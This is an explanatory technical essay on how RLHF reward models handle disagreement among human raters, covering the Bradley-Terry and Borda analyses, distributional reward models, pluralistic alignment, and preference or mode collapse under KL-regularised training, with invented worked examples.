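# Optimising a language model against a predicted distribution of human preferences

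## From one reward score to a predicted distribution of judgments

Large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text and are then trained further to make their answers more useful to people. The best-known method for this later stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers that the model has written, a separate model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and the developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores. The method assumes that one score can represent everybody's judgment of an answer. But people often disagree about answers, and several groups of researchers have built scoring models that predict the distribution of different people's judgments. A distribution does not by itself determine which answer is best, as a single score seemed to, so the developer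 has to decide how to rank the answers.

Researchers call a language model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over the responses it could give to a prompt. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training sequence. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. The developer fits a reward model, which scores responses, to many such choices. Further training then increases the policy's expected reward minus a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference model (typically the language model as it was before this stage).

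The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If response $a$ has reward $r(a)$ and response $b$ has reward $r(b)$, the probability that a person prefers $a$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula treats a dissenting choice as noise around a shared opinion, just as repeated measurements of a table scatter around its true length.

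### An invented example

Suppose that many users ask a chatbot to explain Schrödinger's cat, and that 60% of them want a short answer and 40% want a detailed one. They score three possible responses out of ten. The numbers are invented.

| Response | Users who want a short answer (60%) | Users who want detail (40%) | Mean score | Variance of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, short | 9 | 2 | 6.2 | 11.76 |
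| B, detailed | 3 | 9 | 5.4 | 8.64 |
| C, medium | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 0 |

A has the highest mean, although 40% of users find it nearly useless. Everyone finds C tolerable and nobody likes it best.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

A reward model that receives only the prompt and the response has no information about which kind of user made a given comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context, which they define as anything that affects a person's judgment but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is the obvious example. The rater's instructions are another, when a developer pools data from raters who followed different instructions. HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, combines comparisons in which raters chose the more helpful response with comparisons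 in which they chose the less harmful one, and a reward model trained on the whole set does not receive the criterion as input. Hidden context also includes a rater's momentary lapses.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved what happens when a developer pools such data and fits the Bradley-Terry model anyway. The fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response wins against the alternatives:

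$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of responses, and $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons that $a$ wins against $b$, with a tie counting as half. The name comes from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons that cover all pairs equally often, and a reward model that can assign any score to any response.

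Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that responses that win more often get higher rewards. At the best fit, slightly raising or lowering any one response's reward does not improve the loss. This is true only when the response's average win rate under the fitted formula equals its average win rate in the data. The fitted win rate rises with the reward, so matching a higher win rate requires a higher reward.

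In the Schrödinger example, 60% of users prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 60% prefer C to B. The average win rates against the other two responses are therefore 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards are about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B. These rewards put the responses in the same order as their mean scores, but only by coincidence. If the users who want detail gave A a score of 1 instead of 2, its mean would fall to 5.8, below C's 6.0. No user's ranking of the three responses would change, so the comparisons would come out the same and the reward model would still put A first.

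Siththaranjan and colleagues state precisely how average utility differs from the Borda count. Average utility is the mean of everyone's scores for a response. The Borda count first converts each person's score into a percentile, the fraction of all alternatives that the person rates lower, and then averages the percentiles. If a person's scores are roughly normally distributed, the conversion flattens very high and very low scores, so strong feelings count for less. In their example of the harm this can do, a hypothetical chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. The information matters so much to the minority who need the grant that its average utility is high, but its Borda count is low, so training removes it. Flattening can also help, because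 a rule that gives full weight to extreme scores can let the people with the strongest feelings decide the outcome.

The Bradley-Terry ranking does match the ranking by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, independently and without odd features. But Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two rankings can diverge even when, for every pair of responses, most people prefer the one with the higher average utility. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, because comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another.

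A small simulation shows the failure. The alternatives are numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility for a number is the number itself. From 0.8 upward, half of the judgments give twice the number and the other half give zero, so average utility still equals the number and is highest at 1. In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk on the work, Hadfield-Menell (2023) describes the learned reward as peaking just before the disputed region begins. This follows from the definition of the Borda count, because a number just under 0.8 wins about 90% of its comparisons and a number just over it wins about 45%.

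According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count of a response depends on the other responses in the comparison set, so a batch with many near-copies of one answer can shift the rewards. Many developers also reduce each comparison to the majority's choice before training, and the fitted model then follows the Copeland rule instead of Borda. The Copeland rule counts how many head-to-head majority contests a response wins, so a 51% win counts as much as a unanimous one. Halpern and colleagues say Borda tends to favor broadly acceptable responses over polarizing ones, although the polarizing answer A still comes first in the Schrödinger example.

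### Fitting a distribution

A developer who wants to keep the disagreement can train on the share of annotators who preferred each response instead of the majority vote. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that a Bradley-Terry model can express this information only by shrinking the gap between two rewards. The fitted gap between A and C above is 0.27. Two responses that everybody finds almost equally good could produce the same gap, so nobody could tell from the rewards alone whether the population was divided or indifferent.

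A distributional reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues built two versions, both of which learn from the same pairwise choices as an ordinary reward model. In the mean-and-variance version, the network outputs a mean $m_a$ and a standard deviation $s_a$ for each response $a$, which together define a bell curve. The predicted probability that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ is the chance that a random draw from $a$'s curve exceeds a random draw from $b$'s curve:

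$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_a - m_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

The symbol $\Phi$ stands for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When a rater has chosen $a$, the loss is $-\log P(a \succ b)$, which is small if the network gave that choice a high probability. Large standard deviations pull the predicted probability toward 50%, so the network can account for split votes on a response by widening its curve. In the categorical version, the network spreads probability over $n$ evenly spaced score levels, and $p_a(i)$ is the probability that response $a$ gets level $i$. The loss is again $-\log P(a \succ b)$, now with

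$$P(a \succ b) = \sum_{i} p_a(i)\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,p_b(i) + \sum_{j<i} p_b(j)\right]$$

Response $a$ wins when its level is higher, and a tie counts as half a win. In the simulation with numbers between 0 and 1, both versions predicted a wide spread in the disputed region.

Both losses treat the scores of $a$ and $b$ as independent draws, which is a weakness when the same people judge both responses. If we draw scores for A and B separately from their true distributions in the Schrödinger example, A scores higher 36% of the time and ties 24% of the time, for a predicted win rate of 48%. But 60% of users prefer A to B. A model with exactly the right distribution for every response would therefore predict the comparisons wrongly, and training on them would push it away from the right distributions.

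*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the assumption. During training, its mean-and-variance model includes a correlation between the two scores, set in proportion to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. The model also learns from how strongly each annotator preferred a response. A score difference of less than 0.5 represents a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 a slight preference, and anything larger a significant one. Because the correlation can't be negative, it helps with responses that people judge alike but doesn't cover a pair like A and B, where the users who score one response high score the other low.

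Pairwise choices also leave the units of the scores undetermined. Fang and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every mean changes no predicted choice, and neither does multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number. A predicted standard deviation of 3 has no meaning until something fixes the scale. Their solution adds two coarse labels for individual responses, which record whether the quality of a response exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of passing each threshold, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then the standard deviation and the mean follow directly:

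$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

Most existing preference datasets lack such labels. In their experiments, Fang and colleagues generated them with other reward models and language-model judges, so model outputs determined the quality scale.

One useful summary does not depend on the scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues define an $r^2$ for hidden context by analogy with ordinary regression:

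$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[m_a]}{\mathrm{Var}[m_a] + \mathbb{E}[\text{predicted variance of } a]}$$

$r^2$ is the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. The rest comes from hidden context. For the true scores in the Schrödinger example, $r^2$ is about 0.02, because the three mean scores are close together while the users' scores differ widely.

On the HH-RLHF data, the mean-and-variance model had an $r^2$ of 0.89 when trained only on the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 on the harmlessness comparisons, and 0.53 on both combined. The categorical model had 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Combining the two criteria lowered $r^2$ for both models, as expected if $r^2$ reflects hidden context. But the two models' values differ widely on the same data, so an $r^2$ is informative only when compared with others from the same kind of model. Siththaranjan and colleagues also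 used the predicted spread to make a reward model less likely to favor harmful responses.

### What the spread stands for

The spread in a predicted distribution of scores can have two sources. Disagreement variance comes from differences between people, and reward-model uncertainty comes from the model's limited training data. More data removes only the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues state that their method is meant to capture disagreement, and that its predictions need not narrow to a single value even with infinite data.

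In the Schrödinger example, the standard deviation of the scores for A is about 3.4. A developer who surveys 100 random users can estimate A's mean with a standard error of about 0.34, larger than the 0.2 gap between A and C. With 10,000 users, the standard error drops to about 0.03, and A's lead over C becomes clear. The standard deviation stays at about 3.4 because the users are as divided as before.

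The two quantities need different measurements. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a method that trains several value networks, which estimate how much reward an action will bring, and treats the differences among their estimates as uncertainty from limited data. The method measures human disagreement by collecting several annotations of the same item and looking at how they vary. An ensemble of ordinary reward models cannot substitute for these repeated annotations. As *RewardUQ* (2026) explains, the Bradley-Terry model treats a person's choice as random but the reward behind it as a fixed number. Any spread in the reward is then uncertainty about that number. A model with a bell curve for each response treats the reward itself as random, so the spread can represent differences between people.

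A predicted distribution also depends on whose judgments it predicts, which is decided by whoever recruits the raters. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes this choice explicit in software that classifies online comments as toxic. The system predicts how each annotator in a dataset would label a new comment. The person deploying it specifies a jury, for instance six men and six women with an even ethnic split, and the system samples jurors to match, predicts each one's verdict and combines the results. When 18 moderators of online communities composed juries, non-White jurors had 2.9 times the representation, and non-binary jurors 31.5 times the representation, that they had in the juries implied by a large existing dataset. This changed 14% of classifications. Modeling individuals also made predictions more accurate, with a mean absolute error of 0.62 in predicting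 a single juror, against 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one aggregate label. In the Schrödinger example, if the recruited raters had been 40% short-answer users and 60% detail users, A's mean would be 4.8 and B's would be 6.6, so B would replace A as the highest-scoring answer.

### How often people disagree, and how well models predict it

Whether this matters in practice depends on how common real disagreement is. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging when annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs where all the judgments were ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Annotators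 significantly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

The authors then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, several of which can apply to one pair. Length was the most common, appearing in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Formatting appeared in 20% and 32% respectively, prompts that allow more than one reading in 20% and 22%, and aesthetic taste in 14% and 22%. Disagreement between two styles of refusal appeared in 20% of the MultiPref pairs and none of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Outright errors in a response, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, appeared in 14% and 24%. For one MultiPref prompt, annotators split over how technical an explanation of Schrödinger's cat should be. The sorting involves judgment, and the authors agreed with one another moderately (Cohen's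 kappa just under 0.6). Still, most of the causes are differences in what people want, which careful relabeling would not remove.

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether reward models can identify the pairs that divide people. They report AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which people agree. Guessing gives 0.5. For models with a single score, they treated a small gap between the two rewards as a sign of disagreement. For mean-and-variance models, they compared the gap between the means with the predicted standard deviations. For the categorical model, they used the predicted chance that annotators give a response both the lowest and the highest rating. All the models in the table started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

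| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, loss of Siththaranjan and colleagues | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, loss of Zhang and colleagues | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
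| Five rating categories | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

Accuracy is how often the model gives the higher score to the response that an annotator preferred. The single-score models did no better than guessing at finding disagreement, even when they trained on every annotator's label. The distributional models reached an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.65. The original mean-and-variance loss improved detection modestly but greatly reduced accuracy, while the revised loss matched Bradley-Terry's accuracy. The best result came from the model trained on each annotator's separate 1-to-5 rating of each response, which suggests that direct ratings carry information about disagreement that comparisons lose. An AUROC of 0.65 is still a weak signal, because a model given one pair of responses that annotators disagreed about and one that they agreed about would rank the agreed pair as more divisive about a third of the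 time.

Developers could instead ask a general-purpose language model to estimate how people will split. Ni, Fan and colleagues tried this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), testing models of 8 billion to 671 billion parameters on hate speech, emotions and the HelpSteer2 preferences. Asking a model for a percentage worked far better than sampling its answer repeatedly and counting the results. Models trained with rewards for reasoning toward a single verifiable answer, such as the solution to a maths problem, did worse than their conventional counterparts on the items where people were most divided. Conventional models improved when the prompt asked them to reason step by step. Ni and colleagues suspect that training a model toward one correct answer leaves it poorly suited to questions with several defensible answers.

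The shape of the predicted distribution matters as well. A's true distribution has one cluster of scores at 9 and another at 2. A bell curve with the same mean and variance peaks at 6.2 and places about 23% of its probability between 5 and 7, where no user's score falls. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports many real cases of split ratings. In repeated HelpSteer2 ratings of helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 4, 28% of responses had ratings in separate clusters, and 24% had both low and high ratings.

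Their reward model can represent such splits. It passes the prompt and response through a fixed language model, and a small second network then turns random noise into a reward in a series of steps, using the same technique as image generators. Each run gives one possible reward. The default is 32 runs, and the resulting distribution can take any shape, including two separate peaks. A categorical model can also represent two peaks, though its score levels limit the detail.

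Wang and colleagues compared the predicted rewards with the actual spread of human ratings. For helpfulness, the Wasserstein distance (roughly, how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other) was 0.804, against 1.030 for a baseline that predicts the dataset's overall distribution of ratings for every response. For correctness, the new model did better than the same baseline on this measure but slightly worse on two others. They did not test a bell curve or a set of categories fitted to each response separately, so the results do not establish that the more flexible shape reduced the distance.

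The model predicted several peaks more often when people disagreed. It did so for 63.2% of responses with both low and high helpfulness ratings, and for 37.6% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point, so it often predicted a split where people nearly agreed. Some of the predicted spread probably reflects the model's own uncertainty. Wang and colleagues also tested the model on mathematics, science, coding and similar tasks that have correct answers. When they let it abstain on the 30% of cases where the top two responses were hardest to separate, its accuracy on the rest rose by an average of 2.8 percentage points. On a mathematics problem, a wide spread more plausibly indicates uncertainty in the model than expected disagreement among people.

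### Three meanings of pluralism

Even with a perfect prediction, the developer would still have to decide how the policy should respond to a divided population. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three goals, and later work has largely kept its terms.

A model has Overton pluralism if its response covers all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if a significant part of the population would agree with it, or if the evidence for it is suggestive but not conclusive. An Overton response suits a contested moral question better than a request to explain Schrödinger's cat, where users agree on what is true but want explanations of different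 lengths. For that request, the nearest equivalent would be a two-sentence explanation followed by a full one. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless decision can give a fringe view the same standing as a well-supported one.

A model has steerable pluralism if it answers from a given perspective when a user asks for it, or when the system has information about what the user prefers. Such a model would give B to a user who asks for detail and A to one who wants a quick answer. It needs to have this information about the user, and if it has only a demographic label, it may answer with a stereotype. The developer must also decide which perspectives to allow.

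Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer about as often as a reference population would. For prompt $x$, response $y$ and population $G$, the condition is

$$P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) \approx P_G(y \mid x)$$

In the example, 60% of users like A best and 40% like B best, so on one natural reading the model should give A 60% of the time, B 40% of the time, and C never. Sorensen and colleagues think this property is mainly useful for simulating populations, for example to pilot a survey. They note that a model with this property would also reproduce harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and that for many open-ended questions nobody has measured how often people would give each answer. They add that a single model may not be able to satisfy all three definitions at once.

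Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a claim of pluralism is incomplete until it names the people whose preferences define success. A model can match a whole population while making large errors for the groups within it. In their example, two groups of equal size choose an option with probabilities of 80% and 20%. A model that swaps these probabilities still matches the overall figure of 50% exactly. The same failure is possible in the Schrödinger example, where a chatbot could give the short answer A to every user who wants detail and the detailed answer B to two thirds of the users who want a short one. Its answers would still split 60% to 40%, matching the population's preferences.

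## Why maximising average reward produces one kind of answer

Ordinary reward maximization would give all the Schrödinger users the short answer A instead of a 60/40 split of short and detailed answers, even if the reward model predicted the division among users exactly. This happens because of a property of averages, and it affects distributional reward models as much as ordinary ones.

### Averages and mixtures

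Suppose a developer assigns each response $y$ a score $s(y)$ and trains the policy to maximize the average score of its outputs:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, s(y)$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to the prompt. The scores are fixed numbers, so the objective is linear in the probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from B to A changes the average by $0.01 \times (s(A) - s(B))$, whether A starts at 10% or 90%. If A scores higher, every such move raises the average, so the best policy gives A all the probability. With the mean scores from the example, a policy that always gives A averages 6.2, while one that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time averages 5.88. A mixture can match the best single response only when several responses tie for the top score.

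A distributional reward model still leads to one kind of answer if the developer condenses each predicted distribution into one number before averaging. That number could be the mean or a risk-adjusted value that is lower when a response's scores are more spread out. If the developer subtracts a tenth of the variance from the mean, A falls to about 5.0 and B to about 4.5, while C stays at 6.0. The best policy then gives everyone C instead of the previous winner, but its outputs are no more varied. An objective can favor a mixture of responses only if it isn't a plain average of per-response scores. For example, it could depend on how well each group of users fares across all the policy's outputs.

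The size of the majority doesn't affect which response a reward-maximising policy produces. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 51% of labellers prefer one response and 49% prefer another. An accurate reward model gives the first response a slightly higher reward, so a policy that maximises reward alone never produces the second.

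### The optimum with a KL penalty

In practice, developers subtract a KL penalty, mainly to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. The objective becomes

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, s(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. Unlike the average score, the penalty is curved, so each further bit of probability on A costs more than the last, and the best policy can be a mixture.

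To find that policy, consider the benefit of adding a little probability to response $y$. The derivative of the objective is $s(y) - \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) - \beta$. At the optimum this must be the same for every response, because otherwise the policy could gain by moving probability from a response with a lower value to one with a higher value. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

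$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{s(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof of the same formula, and shows that the penalized objective has only one optimum. For two responses, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(s(A)-s(B))/\beta}$$

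Now take A and B as the only possible answers. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 60/40 preference corresponds to a reward gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.405. (With C in the set, the fitted gap between A and B was 0.54, because one reward per response had to account for all three comparisons.) Since $e^{0.405}$ is 1.5, the odds of A against B are the reference model's odds multiplied by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. This gives A the following shares of the policy's answers:

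| Reference model's share for A | A's share at β = 1 | A's share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 98.3% |
| 80% | 85.7% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 27.3% | 93.5% |

Only the first cell matches the population. A smaller β increases the effect of the reward gap, and an uneven reference model shifts the result toward the answer it already makes more likely. Tuning β can't always correct for this. If the reference model gives A 80%, a very large β leaves A at 80% and a smaller one raises it further, so no setting brings A down to the population's 60%.

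If the reference model gives B the higher probability instead, β determines which answer is more likely after optimisation. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two answers are equally likely when the reward gap equals β times the difference between their log probabilities under the reference model. If the reference model gives A a probability of 20%, this happens at a β of about 0.29. Most users get B when β is higher than that and A when it is lower.

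### Preference collapse

Before Xiao and colleagues, researchers often blamed the reward model when a trained policy failed to reflect diverse preferences, arguing that one reward cannot express what many people want or that the reward model had too little data. Xiao and colleagues argue that the policy would be biased even with a perfect reward model. The table illustrates this, because the reward gap is correct in all six cells. The KL penalty carries the reference model's biases into the final policy, and the reference model has not yet been through preference training. Xiao and colleagues say that stopping training early reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the optimum itself is biased.

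In the extreme case, the reference model gives one of two responses almost no probability, and so does the trained policy. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse, meaning that a minority's preferences have virtually no effect on the policy. The same can happen to a majority's preferences. If the reference model gave B 99% and β were 1, the trained policy would give A only 1.5%, although 60% of users prefer A.

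Xiao and colleagues also considered replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence, a type of measure of how far one distribution is from another. The reference probability still multiplies a function of the reward, so an uneven reference model still biases the result. With any of these alternatives, that function is no longer exponential, and even the top-left cell of the table no longer matches the Bradley-Terry preference exactly. They propose a different training term whose optimum reproduces the preference split.

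The choice of divergence can still change how much probability the less-preferred answer keeps. The penalty above is the reverse KL divergence, which averages the log ratio over the policy's own outputs. The forward KL divergence averages it over the reference model's outputs instead. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimum is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - s(y)}$$

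where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest score, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. With an even reference model, this formula gives A 59.8% at β = 1 and 89.2% at β = 0.1, compared with 98.3% for reverse KL. At β = 0.001, B keeps about 0.12% of the probability under forward KL and less than one part in $10^{176}$ under reverse KL. For most users the two would look the same, but B's share shrinks roughly in proportion to β in one case and exponentially in the other.

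Xiao and colleagues measured how uneven reference models are in practice, using two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and a version of the HH-RLHF data. For each prompt, they generated two responses and computed the probability of one relative to the other. Under the reference model, these relative probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward model's preference probabilities for the same responses were spread much more evenly. They suspect that response length is responsible. A response's probability is the product of one factor per token (a word or piece of a word), so it tends to shrink exponentially as the response gets longer.

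After standard RLHF with β = 1, the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities and the reward model's preferences averaged 2.23 for Llama-2-7B and 1.16 for OPT-1.3B, where 0 is a perfect match. A policy that always put all its probability on the response with the higher reward would average at most 0.69. The larger values suggest that the policies often strongly favoured the response with the lower reward, so the reference model's influence probably mattered more than any exaggeration of the majority's preference.

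This measurement compares two exact strings, but users care about kinds of answer. A detailed explanation can be worded in many more ways than a short one, so detailed answers may be common even if each wording is very improbable. Relative probabilities of two strings near 0 and 1 therefore don't show that a whole kind of answer has disappeared. If all the wordings of an answer earn the same reward, the formula for the optimum applies to their combined probability.

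### From the optimum to actual training

GX-Chen and colleagues report that developers commonly set β to around 0.001. At that setting, if two responses are equally likely under the reference model, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the one with the higher reward more than $10^{43}$ times as probable at the optimum. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since only the ratio of the reward difference to β matters, but small values of β allow very little variety.

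*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that, under KL regularization, every response keeps a nonzero probability as long as the reference model gives it one. From this it draws the apparently opposite conclusion, that KL regularization prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but it places no useful limit on how concentrated the probability can become. A response with a probability of one in $10^{43}$ satisfies it, though no user would ever see that response.

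If two responses earn the same reward, the exponential factor cancels and their odds stay the same as under the reference model. If the reference model favours one over the other 80 to 20, the trained policy does too, at every value of β. Such ties are common when developers train models on problems with checkable answers, where every correct solution earns 1 and every incorrect one earns 0. According to *PRISM* (2026), models trained on such problems tend to repeat the same solution patterns, which limits the gains from sampling more attempts.

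GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary objective ended up producing only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which the original model already favored.

The formula doesn't fully explain this result. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the original odds between 1 and 2, so a run that starts with a moderate preference for 1 should finish with the same preference. A run that settles on 2 has reversed it. The training process must have pushed the runs further than the objective required, probably because a policy learns only from the answers it samples, so an answer that gets ahead by chance is reinforced more and gets further ahead.

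In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-level Mode Collapse In Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) analyse idealised learning dynamics and conclude that maximising expected reward itself pushes a policy toward one outcome. Weak exploration and weak regularisation, they argue, don't fully explain the collapse. They say that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. They divide each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it, so that rare successes count for more. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an irreversible contraction during training on checkable answers, in which valid alternatives become so improbable that the policy stops sampling them.

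GX-Chen and colleagues changed the reward instead. Their method leaves the reward of poor responses alone. For each response $y$ above a quality threshold, it substitutes

$$\bar{R}(y) = R(z) + \beta\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right]$$

where $R$ is the original reward and $z$ is a good response to which the reference model gives high probability. Putting this reward into the formula for the reverse-KL optimum cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so every response above the threshold gets the same probability. On the number task, many runs then produced 1 and 2 almost equally often. The method equalizes good answers and ignores how many people prefer each one, so if A and B both passed the threshold, each would get the same share instead of 60% and 40%.

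A more realistic experiment found much less collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts with a learned reward model, then tested it on creative requests. The model gave an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of answer before training, and 3.96 and 3.88 after training with two standard algorithms. These drops are smaller than the standard errors of about 0.25. Diversity of meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, while the variety of word sequences rose. The modified reward gave 4.14 distinct kinds of answer with the reverse KL penalty and 4.62 with the forward one. The formula describes the result of perfect optimization, and a training run of ordinary length can stop well short of it.

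Researchers still disagree about how much the choice of divergence matters. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, call it a neglected remedy for lost diversity. They address a common result of training on checkable answers, where a model becomes more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame reverse KL for reinforcing the first successful solution that training finds. GX-Chen and colleagues answer this kind of argument by saying that a sufficiently flexible model, optimized perfectly, will match its target distribution under either direction of KL. They therefore consider the target more important, and it depends on the rewards, the reference model and β. The two positions are compatible if the direction of KL affects how training proceeds, while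 the rewards, the reference model and β mostly determine where it would eventually end.

### Raters' preference for typical text

Preference data can also reduce variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favor familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They base the hypothesis on psychological research showing that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge easily processed statements as truer and better. As a measure of typicality, they use the log probability that a pretrained model assigns to a response, and they write the reward as

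$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

plus a noise term that depends only on the prompt. Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the usefulness of the response, and $\alpha$ measures how much raters favor typical text. Substituting this reward into the KL optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

A positive $\alpha$ raises the reference probabilities to a power above 1, which makes likely responses more likely and unlikely ones less likely. Suppose responses A and B were equally useful and the reference model gave A a probability of 80%. With no typicality bias, A would stay at 80%. With $\alpha = 0.5$, A would rise to 88.9% at β = 1 and to 99.98% at β = 0.1. Because the bias acts as a tiebreaker, it should matter most for requests with many equally good answers, such as a request for a joke.

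To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether typicality predicted which one raters found more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 when they measured typicality with one large pretrained model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in relative typicality raised the odds that a response was the more helpful one by 42% to 47%. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

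These results show that typicality predicts ratings, but equally correct responses can still differ in quality. Clear, well-organized writing may be both more probable under a pretrained model and more helpful, and the regression's estimate of typicality bias would include the effect of that helpfulness. The estimates also use the average log probability per token, whereas the formula for the optimum uses the log probability of the whole response, so a developer can't insert 0.57 directly into the exponent.

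In a broader check across four preference datasets, five pretrained models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, where chance would be 50%. This check did not control for correctness, and GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets, so it is weaker evidence about human raters than the HelpSteer analysis.

A rater comparing two jokes may sincerely prefer the more familiar one, and that isn't necessarily a mistake. The problem appears only when thousands of people ask for a joke and all get the same one, which a rater who sees a single pair can't register. Ordinary preference data therefore records how good a response is on its own and contains little information about the value of variety.

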